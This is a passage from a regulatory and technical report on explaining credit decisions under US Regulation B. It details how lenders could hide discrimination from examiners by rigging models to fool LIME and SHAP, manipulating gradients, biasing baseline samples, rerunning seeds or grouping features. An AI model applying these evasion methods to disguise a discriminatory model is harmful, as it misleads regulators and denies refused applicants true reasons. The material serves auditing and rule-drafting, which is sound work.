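The disagreement matters because the applicant may act on the letter. If it names utilisation, she may pay down her cards, but raising her utilisation score to the near-pass average would bring her total to 180, which is still a refusal. If it names payment history, raising that score to the average for all applicants would bring her total to 190, which is also a refusal. She can't learn from either reason what it would take to pass.

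The choice of method can also keep a factor out of the letter. If the lender gives two reasons, the first method produces utilisation and payment history, and the second produces payment history and employment. An employment factor that rewards unbroken years with one employer could act as a proxy for sex, because women more often interrupt their careers to look after children. A lender that does not want to draw attention to employment can use the near-pass comparison, under which the applicant is only 5 points short on that factor.

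The ban on leaving out a principal reason does not prevent this, because employment is a principal reason under one method and a minor one under the other. The consumer commenters of 1982 therefore had a valid concern, even about a model simple enough to check by hand. The comment on methods does not require the lender to tell the applicant which comparison it used. An examiner who has the scorecard and the averages can at least redo the calculation both ways in a few minutes.

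### When features interact

The commentary's methods require a separate score for the applicant on each factor. Many machine-learning models do not produce such scores, because the effect of one feature depends on the values of others.

A problem arises if the invented scorecard also deducts another 30 points from any applicant who has both a poor payment history and high utilisation. The refused applicant has both, so her total falls to 130. Nobody in the near-pass group has either. The 30 points belong to neither factor alone, because fixing either one would restore all of them.

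| How to assign the extra 30 points | Payment history, points short | Utilisation, points short | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| All to payment history | 45 | 20 | Payment history |
| All to utilisation | 15 | 50 | Utilisation |
| Half to each | 30 | 35 | Utilisation |

Shapley values split the loss equally. If payment history enters first, it changes nothing and utilisation then costs 30 points; in the other order, the roles are reversed. Nair and colleagues derive this split from first principles for a model with two features and an interaction, $f = b_0 + b_1x_1 + b_2x_2 + b_{12}x_1x_2$. With $D$ for the declined applicant and $A$ for the accepted one, the contribution of the first feature is

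$$E_1 = \big(b_1 + b_{12}\,\bar x_2\big)\,\big(x_1^D - x_1^A\big),$$

where $\bar x_2$ is the midpoint between the two applicants' values of the second feature. The part with $b_1$ is the first feature's own effect, and the part with $b_{12}$ is its share of the interaction. An equal split is reasonable, but Regulation B does not prescribe it. A lender that assigned the whole penalty to payment history could say that the model had really scored that factor, and the commentary gives an examiner no separate factor scores with which to compare the result. "Substantially similar" is hard to apply when the two reference methods have no definite result of their own.

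Nair and colleagues also let the lender choose the accepted applicant. They report that lenders commonly use a reference point with values at or near the maximum, and suggest that a median might be more reasonable. Another option is a counterfactual, the nearest point at which the model would have approved the loan. They warn that LIME will not work if the declined and accepted applicants are so far apart that a straight line fits the model badly between them.

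A further choice is whether to treat related features separately or together. Their example uses simulated data on 50,000 customers and a neural network with ten features. One refused applicant had a predicted default probability of 86%. When the features were treated separately, the largest contributions came from the number of accounts 30 days overdue (31%), the amount overdue (29%), the age of her credit record (27%) and the number of accounts 60 days overdue (17%). A letter giving these four reasons would have mentioned arrears three times.

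Nair and colleagues therefore combined closely related features and treated each group as one. Arrears then accounted for 76% of the difference and credit age for 30%, with small negative contributions from the rest. Grouping makes the letter more useful and avoids some unrealistic inputs, such as a customer who owes an overdue amount but has no overdue accounts. But whoever chooses the groups affects which reasons rank highest.

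### Two groups of applicants who just passed

A lender that uses the first method still has to decide which near-pass applicants to use. In *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, Sudjianto and Burakov (2026) tested how much this choice matters for gradient-boosted models, which add up the outputs of many small decision trees. They simulated credit records, trained a model that refused the riskiest 20% of applicants, and calculated Shapley values for 400 refused applicants in each of five runs. They sorted the features into six groups, such as arrears and revolving credit, which is mainly credit card debt.

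Each refused applicant was compared with 50 people who had just passed. These were either chosen at random from everyone who had just passed or were the 50 in that group most similar to the applicant, according to the model. Switching between the two comparison groups changed the leading reason for refusal for 32% of these applicants.

Error in the model had little effect by comparison. Because the data were simulated, Sudjianto and Burakov could replace the trained model with the true formula for default risk. When they did, the leading reason stayed the same for 93% of applicants. A lender could therefore validate its model thoroughly without reducing the larger source of variation.

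This example describes one applicant, chosen because the change was unusually large. She had an account more than 90 days overdue and was using 53% of her $30,809 revolving credit limit. These are her Shapley values in log-odds of default, where a positive number counts against her.

| Feature group | Compared with a random near-pass sample | Compared with similar near-pass applicants |
|---|---|---|
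| Arrears | 1.87 | 0.61 |
| Revolving credit | −0.07 | 1.14 |
| Age of credit record | 0.40 | 0.00 |
| Other groups combined | −0.44 | 0.01 |

People in the random sample also used 53% of their limits on average, so her card debt looked normal and her arrears stood out. The similar applicants had all been in arrears but used only 27% of their limits, so compared with them, her card debt stood out. Her record and the model were the same in both columns.

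A lender using the first column could also send her a misleading letter. The age of her credit record is the second-largest item against her, yet her oldest account was more than 24 years old, compared with an average of less than seven years in the random sample. Sudjianto and Burakov had deliberately built the simulation so that, at high utilisation, a younger record meant lower risk. Since the commentary lets a lender name a factor without saying how it counted, the lender could write only "length of credit history", which almost anyone would take to mean that her history was too short.

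This simulation included an artificial reversal and used no real refusal letters, so the figure for an actual lender may be higher or lower than 32%. It is also unclear whether the similar-applicant version fits the commentary, which describes an average over applicants near the pass mark and does not mention selecting those who resemble the person refused. Sudjianto and Burakov note that the official text does not specifically address Shapley values for groups of features.

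### The withdrawn circulars on AI

The CFPB once tried to settle how these duties apply to AI. Circular 2022-03 covered lenders that rely on AI or other complex algorithms at any stage of a credit decision, according to a summary by the law firm Krieg DeVault. Under that circular, complexity does not excuse a lender from giving specific and accurate reasons. Regulation B's sample forms list common reasons for refusal, and in Circular 2023-03 the CFPB warned lenders not to tick the nearest one if the actual reason was different.

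The CFPB withdrew both documents on 12 May 2025, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance*. They were among 67 withdrawn that day. The withdrawal is "not necessarily final", according to the notice quoted in America's Credit Unions' *Withdrawn! Sixty-Seven Pieces of Guidance Withdrawn by the CFPB*, but the Bureau should not enforce or rely on the documents in the meantime. The National Consumer Law Center, an advocacy group, considers many of them useful in consumer litigation and has published advice on how lawyers can keep using them in court (NCLC 2025).

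The withdrawal did not change the commentary. A lender that uses a neural network must still disclose the actual reasons and may not omit a principal one. But it no longer has a current official statement of how that duty applies to a model without separate factor scores, where the commentary needs the most interpretation.

### The 2026 rule on disparate impact

On 22 April 2026 the CFPB published a rule that removed disparate impact from Regulation B, effective 21 July. Disparate impact occurs when a policy that looks neutral puts a protected group at a disadvantage without a legitimate justification, whereas disparate treatment means treating someone differently because of a protected characteristic. Regulation B had recognised disparate impact claims since 1977 under the name "effects test", and its commentary had warned that even neutral factors in a credit scoring system could be open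 to challenge. The CFPB deleted that warning and added a statement that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not recognise the effects test.

The legal dispute is over whether the Act's wording allows disparate-impact claims. The Act forbids discrimination "on the basis of" race, sex and other characteristics. The CFPB argued that it lacks the language about effects that led the Supreme Court to allow such claims under other laws, and that the Federal Reserve Board had relied only on congressional reports to support them. Opponents replied that the Court itself had used "on the basis of" when describing disparate impact in employment. They also pointed out that the Act makes intent a factor in setting punitive damages, which would be odd if every violation were intentional. The Supreme Court has not decided the question for credit.

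The CFPB received about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed. Several commenters warned that disparate-impact claims matter particularly for AI-driven credit models, because intentional discrimination is hard to prove. Supporters answered that the ban on disparate treatment still covers a lender that deliberately uses a proxy.

Mondaq's *Regulation B Rulemaking Finalized* advises lenders to focus compliance work under the Act on disparate treatment and proxies, but to continue disparate-impact analysis because the Fair Housing Act and many state laws still require it. Federal enforcement has narrowed further, however. Berry (2026) reported in *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact* that the Federal Trade Commission also stopped enforcing disparate-impact claims in August.

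Courts may overturn the rule. One lawsuit is pending in federal court in Washington, and the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers filed another in federal court in Boston on 29 October (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*). Greenberg Traurig considers it unclear whether courts will accept the CFPB's interpretation (*CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards*).

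While the rule stands, federal review of credit models outside housing will probably focus more on whether the lender used a protected characteristic or a deliberate proxy. This is an inference from the change in the law, not a statement in the rule. If a lender approved 70% of men and 50% of women, an examiner applying the effects test could ask the lender to justify the gap. The examiner could calculate it from the decisions alone, and no SHAP chart could change it. Now the gap may still be evidence, but the examiner also has to show disparate treatment, and a SHAP chart that gives sex zero attribution looks like a good defence. A lender can manufacture that kind of result, as Slack and colleagues did for race.

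Deliberate proxies are an even harder case. In the town from the first section, the district perfectly predicts membership in the protected group, so a model that uses only the district would refuse the same people as one that uses group membership. An unmanipulated SHAP chart would attribute the model's decisions entirely to the district. Whether the bank broke the federal rule would then depend on why it included the district, and the bank's emails and development records are better evidence of that than any attribution.

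## How a model can hide a feature from LIME and SHAP

LIME and Kernel SHAP query a model with unrealistic, altered records. In 2020 Slack and colleagues exploited this by building models that decided real cases purely by race or sex but behaved harmlessly whenever a record looked altered. The explanations then reflected the harmless behaviour, which real people rarely or never encountered.

Slack and colleagues assumed that a model's owner must give customers and regulators black-box access before using the model. A bank that computes its own charts could falsify them without rigging the model. But a rigged model hides the feature even when the examiner installs the software herself, picks the applicants and runs everything correctly.

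In symbols, with $f$ for the discriminatory model and $\psi$ for a harmless one, the owner submits the combined model

$$e(x) = \begin{cases} f(x) & \text{if } x \text{ looks like a real record,} \\ \psi(x) & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The harmless part bases its output on a decoy, a feature unrelated to race or sex. Neither LIME nor Kernel SHAP checks whether the model treats altered and real records the same way. A law that names the method makes it easier for the owner to hide the model's use of race or sex, because the owner knows what kind of altered records the examiner will submit.

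### The bank's town with a rigged model

The example from the first section shows the effect. Group membership (A) and living in the district (P) have the same value in every real record, and Z is whether the applicant applied online. The original, openly discriminatory model outputs A, where 1 means refusal. The rigged model outputs A when A and P are equal, and Z when they differ.

| Record (A, P, Z) | Occurs in the town | Open model | Rigged model |
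|---|---|---|---|
| (0,0,0) | Yes | 0 | 0 |
| (0,0,1) | Yes | 0 | 0 |
| (1,1,0) | Yes | 1 | 1 |
| (1,1,1) | Yes | 1 | 1 |
| (1,0,0) | No | 1 | 0 |
| (0,1,0) | No | 0 | 0 |
| (1,0,1) | No | 1 | 1 |
| (0,1,1) | No | 0 | 1 |

The models differ on only two records, (1,0,0) and (0,1,1), and nobody in the town has either, so both models refuse the same real people. For the applicant (1,1,1) and the baseline (0,0,0), the Shapley value of Z in the rigged model is calculated as follows.

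| Already present | Output without Z | Output with Z | Change | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1/3 |
| A | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1/6 |
| P | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1/6 |
| A and P | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1/3 |

Z's Shapley value is 1/3, all of it from the two middle rows, which compare people who do not exist. The rigged model outputs 1 exactly when at least two of the three features are 1, so it treats all three alike and their Shapley values must be equal. A, P and Z therefore get 1/3 each, whereas they got 1, 0 and 0 with the open model. LIME also gives the three features equal coefficients, whatever its width setting, if it draws both values of every feature equally often.

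The compliance officer would read that applying online counted as much as belonging to the group, when in fact group membership alone determines every real decision.

Group membership still appears in the chart, though, because two of the mixed records that SHAP builds, (0,0,1) and (1,1,0), describe real people, and the rigged model has to decide those by A. If it output Z for them instead, SHAP would give Z the full credit of 1 and A none, but the bank would then be deciding real applications by whether they arrived online. An owner who treats more records as altered hides the feature better but changes more real decisions. This trade-off is harsh with three features but much milder with many related features, because almost any mixture of two people's records is then unrealistic.

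### The 2020 experiment

Slack and colleagues tested the idea on three public data sets. COMPAS covers 6,172 criminal defendants in Broward County, Florida, and is named after the risk score that courts there used. Communities and Crime covers 1,994 US communities, and the models predicted whether violent crime in each was above the median. German Credit covers 1,000 loan applicants. Each discriminatory model used only one feature. The COMPAS model used race, predicting high risk for every African-American defendant and low risk for everyone else. The Communities and Crime model used the white share of a community's population, and the German Credit model used the applicant's sex.

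For COMPAS and for Communities and Crime, the researchers invented decoy features with no correlation to race. For German Credit, they used a feature already in the data, the loan rate as a percentage of income. They held out a tenth of each data set for testing, about 617 defendants, 200 communities and 100 loan applicants. In the table, a method counts as misled when a feature other than race or sex ranks first in its explanation.

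| Data set | LIME misled, one decoy | SHAP misled, one decoy | SHAP misled, two decoys | Agreement with the discriminatory model under the SHAP attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 100% | 84% | 67% | 91% |
| Communities and Crime | 100% | 100% | 71% | 75% |
| German Credit | 91% | 85% | Not tested | 80% |

For one defendant, LIME gave race a coefficient of −0.42 before the attack and 0 afterwards. The decoy went from 0 to 0.42.

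SHAP resisted the attack somewhat better than LIME, and it did better with two decoys than with one. With two, the output of the model's harmless part depended on how the decoys combined, so neither was informative alone. SHAP's attributions must add up to the difference between the prediction and the baseline, and when no single feature accounts for that difference, SHAP spreads the credit over several. With two decoys, race still ranked first in about a third of the COMPAS explanations.

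The last column shows how closely each model's decisions match those of the discriminatory model. Models built to fool LIME matched it on every test case, but models built to fool SHAP did not. In German Credit, about 20 of the 100 test applicants got a different decision than the sex-only rule would have given them. This is probably because SHAP's altered records keep some of the applicant's real values, so they resemble real records more closely and are harder for the model to tell apart. When the model misclassifies a real applicant as an altered record, the decoy decides her case. An auditor can look for such decisions in the bank's files as a sign of manipulation.

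Changing the settings of LIME or SHAP did not stop the attacks. The attack on LIME worked equally well at widths from 0.15 to 0.95 times the square root of the number of features, and with a different measure of distance. The attack on SHAP assumed a baseline of 10 typical records but worked as well with 5 or 15, and even better with a baseline of all zeros. A rule that fixed the width or the size of the baseline would therefore not have exposed these models.

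Switching methods sometimes exposed the hidden feature. Models built to hide it from LIME did not hide it from SHAP, while models built to hide it from SHAP had mixed success against LIME. An examiner who unexpectedly runs the other method may therefore catch an owner who prepared for only one. If the law lists both methods, she loses much of that advantage because the owner can prepare for both. Slack and colleagues did not test a model built to hide a feature from both methods.

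The experiment provides limited evidence about banks for two reasons. First, the researchers ran LIME with its binning step switched off, so they did not test the default version for tables, which the first section describes. Second, no lender would use a model based only on sex, since it would be nearly useless for predicting whether borrowers will repay. The attack can in principle start from any discriminatory model, but the experiment does not show how well it would work on a model that uses hundreds of features and gives sex a modest role.

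### Recognising the altered records

The attack fails if the model cannot tell altered records from real ones. Slack and colleagues measured this ability on COMPAS with the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if a detector catches most altered records and rarely flags real ones. When the detector was poor, LIME and SHAP both correctly ranked race first.

LIME worked until the detector's F1 score reached about 0.8, then failed almost completely. SHAP began to give misleading results at about 0.45 but declined gradually, and only a very accurate detector removed race from first place altogether. An ordinary classifier from a free software library was good enough for the results above, which suggests that recognising the altered records is not difficult.

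The quality of the bank's data matters because the more closely its features are related, the easier an altered record is to spot. Credit files contain many such relations. For example, someone with no credit cards has no card balance, and someone aged 22 has not held an account for 24 years. LIME's altered records often break these relations.

### What repeats in 2025 and 2026 found

*SHLIME* (Chauhan, Duguet and colleagues, 2025) repeated the COMPAS experiment before testing a combination of the two methods as a defence. The results were nearly identical to the original ones. LIME failed sharply once the F1 score passed 0.75, and SHAP declined gradually from a score of about 0.5. The repeat mostly used the original code, so it confirms the reported results but adds little evidence about other data or models.

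*Rule of Thumb* (Rawal, Onitiu and colleagues, 2026) followed the original set-up on all three data sets and published the full rankings. The next table gives the share of explanations in which race or sex ranked first, and the share in which it ranked in the top three.

| Data set and decoys | LIME, first | LIME, top three | SHAP, first | SHAP, top three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, one decoy | 0% | 42% | 2% | 77% |
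| COMPAS, two decoys | 0.3% | 17% | 35% | 71% |
| Communities and Crime, one decoy | 0% | 0.5% | 4% | 54% |
| Communities and Crime, two decoys | 0% | 1.5% | 1% | 38% |
| German Credit, one decoy | 0% | 2% | 0% | 45% |

The first-place columns broadly agree with the 2020 results. The largest difference is in Communities and Crime with two decoys, where race still ranked first in 29% of SHAP explanations in 2020 and 1% here.

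SHAP does better in the top-three columns. Someone who reads only the main reason would nearly always miss the discrimination, except on COMPAS with two decoys, but reading the first three features would reveal race or sex in 38% to 77% of cases. A feature can rank second with a very small attribution. But for a model that ignores race, the unconditional version of SHAP gives race zero, apart from sampling error, so even a small value is a reason to ask questions. An examiner with the full list of attributions is much better placed to detect discrimination than an applicant who receives only the top reason in a letter.

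A regulator might keep SHAP and add a test of each explanation's quality. *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth* (Rawal, Delaney et al., 2025) examines two standard scores for this purpose. The first measures how much the model's output changes when the features that an explanation ranks as important are altered. The second does the same for the features ranked as unimportant, and if the explanation is good, the output should change little.

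Researchers recreated ten rigged models and tested whether two scores for explanations gave higher ratings to explanations that put race or sex first than to explanations that put a decoy first. The first score failed on three models and the second on seven. Both scores, like LIME and SHAP, run the model on altered records, so a model that behaves harmlessly on such records can distort both the explanation and its score. A legal clause requiring a SHAP chart and a minimum score of this kind would add little protection.

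All three teams used the attack to test their own methods, and all used data from the original 2020 experiment. Their results establish that the attack works reliably under the conditions of that experiment, but don't show how it would perform on a credit model in actual use.

### Explanations based on gradients

The first demonstrations came a year before the attack on LIME and SHAP and involved neural networks, mostly image classifiers. Researchers often explain these networks with gradients. A gradient measures how fast the output changes when one input, such as the brightness of a pixel, changes slightly. Calculating it normally requires white-box access. The explanation is usually a heat map of the pixels that mattered most.

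Heo, Joo and Moon (2019), in *Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation*, retrained existing networks to produce different heat maps with little loss of accuracy. Some of the new maps always highlighted the frame of the picture. Others highlighted the wrong object, such as a fire engine when the network had recognised an elephant. Accuracy on a standard collection of photographs fell by about 2% for the network's first guess and 1% for its first five guesses. Unlike the models that misled LIME but not SHAP, a network retrained to mislead one heat-map method often misled others too.

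Heo and colleagues also tested a network that predicts people's income from a table of personal data. Its explanations at first gave high importance to race and sex. After retraining, the explanations no longer showed either as important, and the network's accuracy was essentially the same. They imagined a lazy developer who discovers a bias shortly before a regulator's inspection and finds it easier to change the explanation than the model.

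Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, changed the picture instead of the network. They made a barely noticeable change to a photograph of a dog so that its heat map matched that of a photograph of a cat, while the network's classification stayed the same. They repeated this with 100 images for each of six explanation methods, and no classification changed. Here the person who supplies the input controls the explanation, so the model's owner may be the one misled.

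### Why models are free to differ outside the real data

*Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (Anders, Pasliev and colleagues, 2020) explains why such manipulation is possible. Fairwashing means giving explanations that make an unfair model look fair. "Off-manifold" means outside the region where real data lie.

Their simplest example is a bank that scores applicants by sex and income. Sex is 1 for men and −1 for women, and income is on a scale that makes the two comparable. The score is

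$$0.9 \times \text{sex} + 0.1 \times \text{income},$$

so the model discriminates severely against women, and the weights show it. The bank now adds a third feature, the tax that each applicant has paid. Everybody pays 40% of their income, so 0.4 × income − tax is zero for every real applicant. The bank can add any multiple of this zero to the score without changing a single decision. Anders and colleagues added 1,000 times it, which gives

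$$0.9 \times \text{sex} + 400.1 \times \text{income} - 1000 \times \text{tax}.$$

For a woman with an income of 1, who has paid 0.4 in tax, each feature's weight times its value comes to the following.

| Feature | Original model | Rigged model |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | −0.9 | −0.9 |
| Income | 0.1 | 400.1 |
| Tax | Not used | −400 |
| Total | −0.8 | −0.8 |

On a bar chart of the rigged model, the bars for income and tax would be more than 400 times as long as the bar for sex. The bank has left the number for sex unchanged but made it look negligible beside two much larger numbers that almost cancel out.

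The same trick works on the two methods in the US credit rules, which compare the applicant's points with a group's average. Suppose the applicants who just passed are all men with an average income of 1.1. Under the original model, the woman is 1.8 points short on sex and 0.01 short on income. Under the rigged model, she is still 1.8 short on sex but 40.01 short on income, with 40 points in her favour for tax. The letter would give income as the main reason, although a man with her income would have scored 1.8 points more. An examiner could see the problem by reading this scorecard, because it includes sex and has weights of 400.1 and −1,000, but a neural network with millions of parameters has no comparable line to read.

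Income and tax always move together in the real data, so on a graph of the two, all applicants lie on one straight line. The training data determine the model's scores along that line, and therefore how steeply the score rises along it, but not how the score changes away from it. The gradient for income alone measures how the score changes when income changes and tax does not. Such a change moves off the line, so the owner can choose the gradient's value.

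Anders and colleagues proved a general version of this. Let $D$ be the number of inputs and $d$ the number of independent directions in which real data vary. For any model whose gradients stay within limits, and for any explanation that the owner would like to see, there is another model that gives the same output on all real data and whose explanation $h$ is close to the desired one, $h^t$:

$$\frac{1}{D}\sum_{i=1}^{D}\big(h_i - h_i^t\big)^2 \le \frac{d}{D}.$$

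The left side is the average squared difference between the two explanations, rescaled so that it cannot exceed 1. The owner controls the explanation in the $D-d$ directions in which real data do not vary. The explanation can still differ from what the owner wants in the other $d$ directions, and the bound is their share of all $D$ directions.

The theorem gives a strong bound for photographs, which have thousands of pixels but vary in comparatively few ways, so $d/D$ is small. The bound is much weaker for a table of loan data with few columns. In the example with tax, $D$ is 3 and $d$ is 2, which gives a bound of two thirds on a quantity that cannot exceed 1. The example still worked because the weights for income and tax could grow without limit.

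In practice, an approximate construction was enough for Anders and colleagues. They trained image classifiers to produce a heat map shaped like the number 42 for any picture. The maps scored about 0.8 on a similarity scale where 1 means identical to the target, and the classifiers' accuracy changed by about 0.2%. One manipulated network misled three gradient-based methods at once. Anders and colleagues also proposed explanations that are more resistant to manipulation, which ignore the directions in which real data do not vary.

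Popoola and Sheppard (2026), in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, a survey of more than 300 publications, treat deliberate manipulation as an established weakness of post-hoc explanations. But they overstate a theorem by Anders and colleagues, which they describe as proving that no post-hoc method based on axioms can reliably distinguish fair models from unfair ones. The theorem covers only gradients and two related methods, and it assumes that real data occupy only a thin part of the space of possible inputs. A drafter should not cite it as proof that explanations can never be evidence.

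The bank's town is also a small example of this freedom with SHAP. Four of the eight possible records never occur, and a model can output 0 or 1 for each of them, so 2⁴ = 16 models make identical decisions about every real person. For the applicant (1,1,1) and the baseline (0,0,0), the attribution to group membership ranges from 0 to 1 depending on which model the bank submits. It is 1 for the model that outputs A, 0 for the model that outputs P, and 1/3 for the rigged model.

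Researchers call a set of models with similar predictions a Rashomon set. *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (Rawal, Delaney and colleagues, 2026) points out that an owner can choose from such a set a model that makes all the same predictions but yields a false explanation. The bank's past decisions cannot show which of the sixteen models it used, because all sixteen would have made the same decisions.

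### Whether companies have done this

The researchers built the discriminatory models in these studies themselves, and none of the studies reports a case in commercial use. The lack of reported cases is only weak reassurance, because a successful attack would produce an ordinary-looking chart and give nobody a reason to investigate.

A company might also have reasons not to rig its model. Dun & Bradstreet did not need a rigged model to give CK information that contradicted its own profiling. Where nobody runs the explanation software independently, making a false or vague statement is easier. Rigging a model is also legally risky, because a component whose only function is to recognise an examiner's queries would be strong evidence of intent for anyone who obtained the code. A bank that wants a better-looking chart can avoid that risk by leaving the model unchanged and choosing an explanation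 method, baseline or setting that produces one.

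## How the choice of method, settings and data changes the explanation

A bank can change an explanation without changing its model. It chooses the explanation method, the settings, how to group the data and whom to compare the applicant with, and any of these choices can move a feature up or down the list of reasons. Each choice may be easy to defend by itself, so an examiner who sees only the finished chart has little to object to.

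### Four methods for one person

Bordt and colleagues tested how the choice of method changes the explanation of a model that nobody had tampered with. They used records from the 1994 US census to train a model that predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. The model used 12 features and was right for 87% of the people in the test data. They then explained its prediction for one person using LIME, two versions of SHAP and a method based on DiCE, a program that searches for counterfactual explanations.

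The four charts were very different. SHAP's version for tree-based models gave age a large attribution, while the DiCE method ranked capital gains first. A company worried about an age discrimination claim would have a reason to publish the DiCE chart, and could truthfully say that it came from a recognised method.

Bordt and colleagues picked the example from the first six people in the test data and did not count disagreements over the whole set, so it does not show how often methods disagree. In newer census records, they found that LIME and SHAP could give nearly identical or completely different explanations, and often agreed on some features but not on others.

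Researchers can reject a method whose results do not depend on the model, but they cannot determine which of two reasonable methods is correct because they have no true attributions to check them against. Bordt and colleagues conclude that a complicated model has no unique true reason for its decision. That seems right about how much each feature contributed, but narrower questions can have definite answers. For example, changing only an applicant's recorded sex either changes the model's score for her or does not, and every competent tester will get the same result.

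### SHAP as a family of methods

The SHAP package contains several programs for calculating Shapley values. In *Shapley Value-Guided Adaptive Ensemble Learning for Explainable Financial Fraud Detection*, Uddin and Aziz (2026) compared two of them on a neural network that detects fraud in online payments. They ranked the network's features using 200 transactions, once with Deep SHAP, which is designed for neural networks, and once with Kernel SHAP.

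The correlation between the two rankings was 0.49, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. An auditor who repeats a bank's analysis with the other program should therefore expect a noticeably different ranking, even if the bank did nothing wrong. Uddin and Aziz interpret the figure as agreement on about half of the rankings, but a rank correlation does not measure how many features kept their place.

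Uddin and Aziz also tested how much the rankings changed across 30 random samples of 200 transactions. Their measure, which is 1 if every sample produces the same order, was 0.99 for a tree-based model explained with SHAP's program for trees and 0.50 for the neural network explained with Deep SHAP. They therefore consider the tree-based explanations suitable for a bank's regulatory documentation and advise caution with the others. Stability is a reasonable minimum requirement, but it doesn't show that an explanation is correct, because a method can give the same false explanation every time.

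### Running the same program twice

Even the same program can give two different explanations of the same decision. In *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran one SHAP program twice on the same neural network and the same refused applicant from the German Credit data. The network gave a very high probability that she was a bad risk. These were the top three features in each run.

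| First run | Second run |
|---|---|
| Amount of credit | Savings |
| Existing credit lines | Current account status |
| Length of the loan | Credit history |

The lists have nothing in common because the baseline people and feature combinations are sampled at random. Hwang and colleagues used 100 baseline people, a common number in the package's own tutorials. They repeated the test on four data sets with several types of model and found that the leading feature could change between runs even for high-confidence predictions.

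A larger sample can make explanations more stable, but they take longer to compute. Hwang and colleagues cite an earlier study that found this improvement when the sample grew from 100 people to 1,000. Even with a sample of 100, Hwang's team once needed about 24 hours on a graphics processor to explain 9,000 credit records. The package can also summarise the data as a few typical records, which makes repeated runs more alike. But this changes the baseline, so the explanations can differ sharply from those based on the full training data.

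A bank can exploit this variation simply by running the program again. Suppose that an awkward feature drops out of the top three in one run out of five. If the runs are independent, a bank that tries ten of them has a chance of

$$1 - 0.8^{10} \approx 0.89$$

of getting at least one list without that feature. It can then file that list and delete the other nine.

Requiring the bank to report its random seed would not fully solve the problem, because the bank could try ten seeds and report the one whose explanation it liked. In the set-up that Hwang and colleagues used, setting the seed also did not control which feature combinations Kernel SHAP chose, so an auditor who entered the same seed might still get a different result.

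LIME has the same weakness, and its width and number of copies can also be adjusted, as described in the first section. Bordt and colleagues mention research on principled ways to choose the width. A rule could adopt one of these, but the other settings would still be open to choice.

### Grouping ages and races

A bank can also change an explanation by preparing the data differently. *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation* (Hwang, Bell and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a lender refuses a loan to Ann, who is 30. Most of the lender's other customers are older, so SHAP gives her age a high importance. The lender then replaces exact ages with two groups, "under 50" and "50 and above", and runs SHAP again on the same model.

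Age now matters less because replacing a baseline person's age with Ann's cannot change the score when both are recorded as "under 50". With exact ages, replacing 40 with Ann's 30 might have changed it.

Hwang and colleagues tested this on census records of about 46,000 people in Virginia, with a model that predicts whether income exceeds $50,000. For one person, age was the most important feature, with an attribution of 0.99. The researchers then divided ages into 12 ranges of equal width and replaced each person's age with the median for their range. Age's attribution fell to 0.37 and its rank to fifth, while the predicted outcome stayed the same. In some cases age moved by as many as 20 places.

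Race was at least as sensitive to grouping. Putting White and Black people, or White and Asian people, into a single category could reduce the importance of race to almost zero. Hwang and colleagues also wrote a program that searches for the age ranges that best hide the importance of age, and the ranges it found generally worked better than ranges of equal width.

When analysts group ages, the chart explains the model's score for a rounded age instead of the applicant's real one. Analysts often have good reasons for grouping, so it is not evidence of bad faith on its own. An examiner can discover the grouping by asking for the exact records the bank fed into the explanation software.

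### Choosing who is in the baseline

The bank can also choose the baseline, as in the example of the two averages for the invented US scorecard. Even if a rule specifies the baseline group, someone still has to select people from it. *Fool SHAP with Stealthily Biased Sampling* (Laberge, Aïvodji and colleagues, 2022) studied how a company could select them dishonestly during an audit.

In their scenario, the auditor receives the model's scores for everyone and sees that women score lower than men on average. The company replies that legitimate features, such as physical strength for a job that involves lifting, explain the gap. To check, the auditor decides to use SHAP to divide the gap among the features, with women as the people to explain and men as the baseline. For privacy reasons, the company sends only a sample of each group's records, and it chooses which men to include.

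To see why the choice matters, suppose a model deducts 40 points from women on low incomes and nothing from anyone else. The table shows SHAP's explanation for one of these women.

| Men in the baseline | Attribution to sex | Attribution to income |
|---|---|---|
| All on low incomes | −40 | 0 |
| Half on low and half on high incomes | −30 | −10 |
| All on high incomes | −20 | −20 |

If the company sends only men with high incomes, sex and income appear equally important, although a low income does not lower a man's score. Comparing these men's scores with those of all men would not reveal the selection, because every man in the example gets the same score.

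The trick depends on the interaction between sex and income. In a model that adds up separate points for each feature, sex gets the same attribution whichever men are in the baseline.

Laberge and colleagues automated the selection for real data. For each man $j$, the company calculates $\Phi_j$, the attribution that sex would get if he were the only person in the baseline. It then gives each man a probability $\omega_j$ of entering the sample, choosing the probabilities that minimise

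$$\beta\sum_j \omega_j\,\Phi_j + \lambda\,W.$$

The sum is the attribution that sex will get on average, and $\beta$ is 1 or −1, matching the sign of the original attribution. $W$ measures how far the scores in the biased sample differ from the scores of all men, and $\lambda$ sets how much weight the company puts on avoiding detection.

They carried out 46 such attacks on four data sets, with 200 records in each sample. The attacks reduced the attribution to the sensitive feature by a median of about 90% for race in the COMPAS data and for age in a Portuguese bank's marketing data, and by a median of about 50% for sex in the 1994 census data and for the white share of the population in the Communities and Crime data.

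The auditor ran two standard statistical tests on the scores and consistently failed to detect the manipulation, partly because the attack rejected any set of probabilities that the same tests would catch 10% of the time or more. A test that the company did not expect might work better. Rerunning SHAP on the records the auditor received would only reproduce the company's numbers, because the bias is in the records. The attack would fail if she drew the sample herself.

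### A simple model in place of the real one

Instead of attributions, a company can offer a simple model that imitates the complicated one and present it as an explanation of how decisions are made. Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues (2019) studied this practice in *Fairwashing*, the paper that introduced the term. Their simple models were rule lists, which are short, readable chains of "if this, then that, otherwise" statements.

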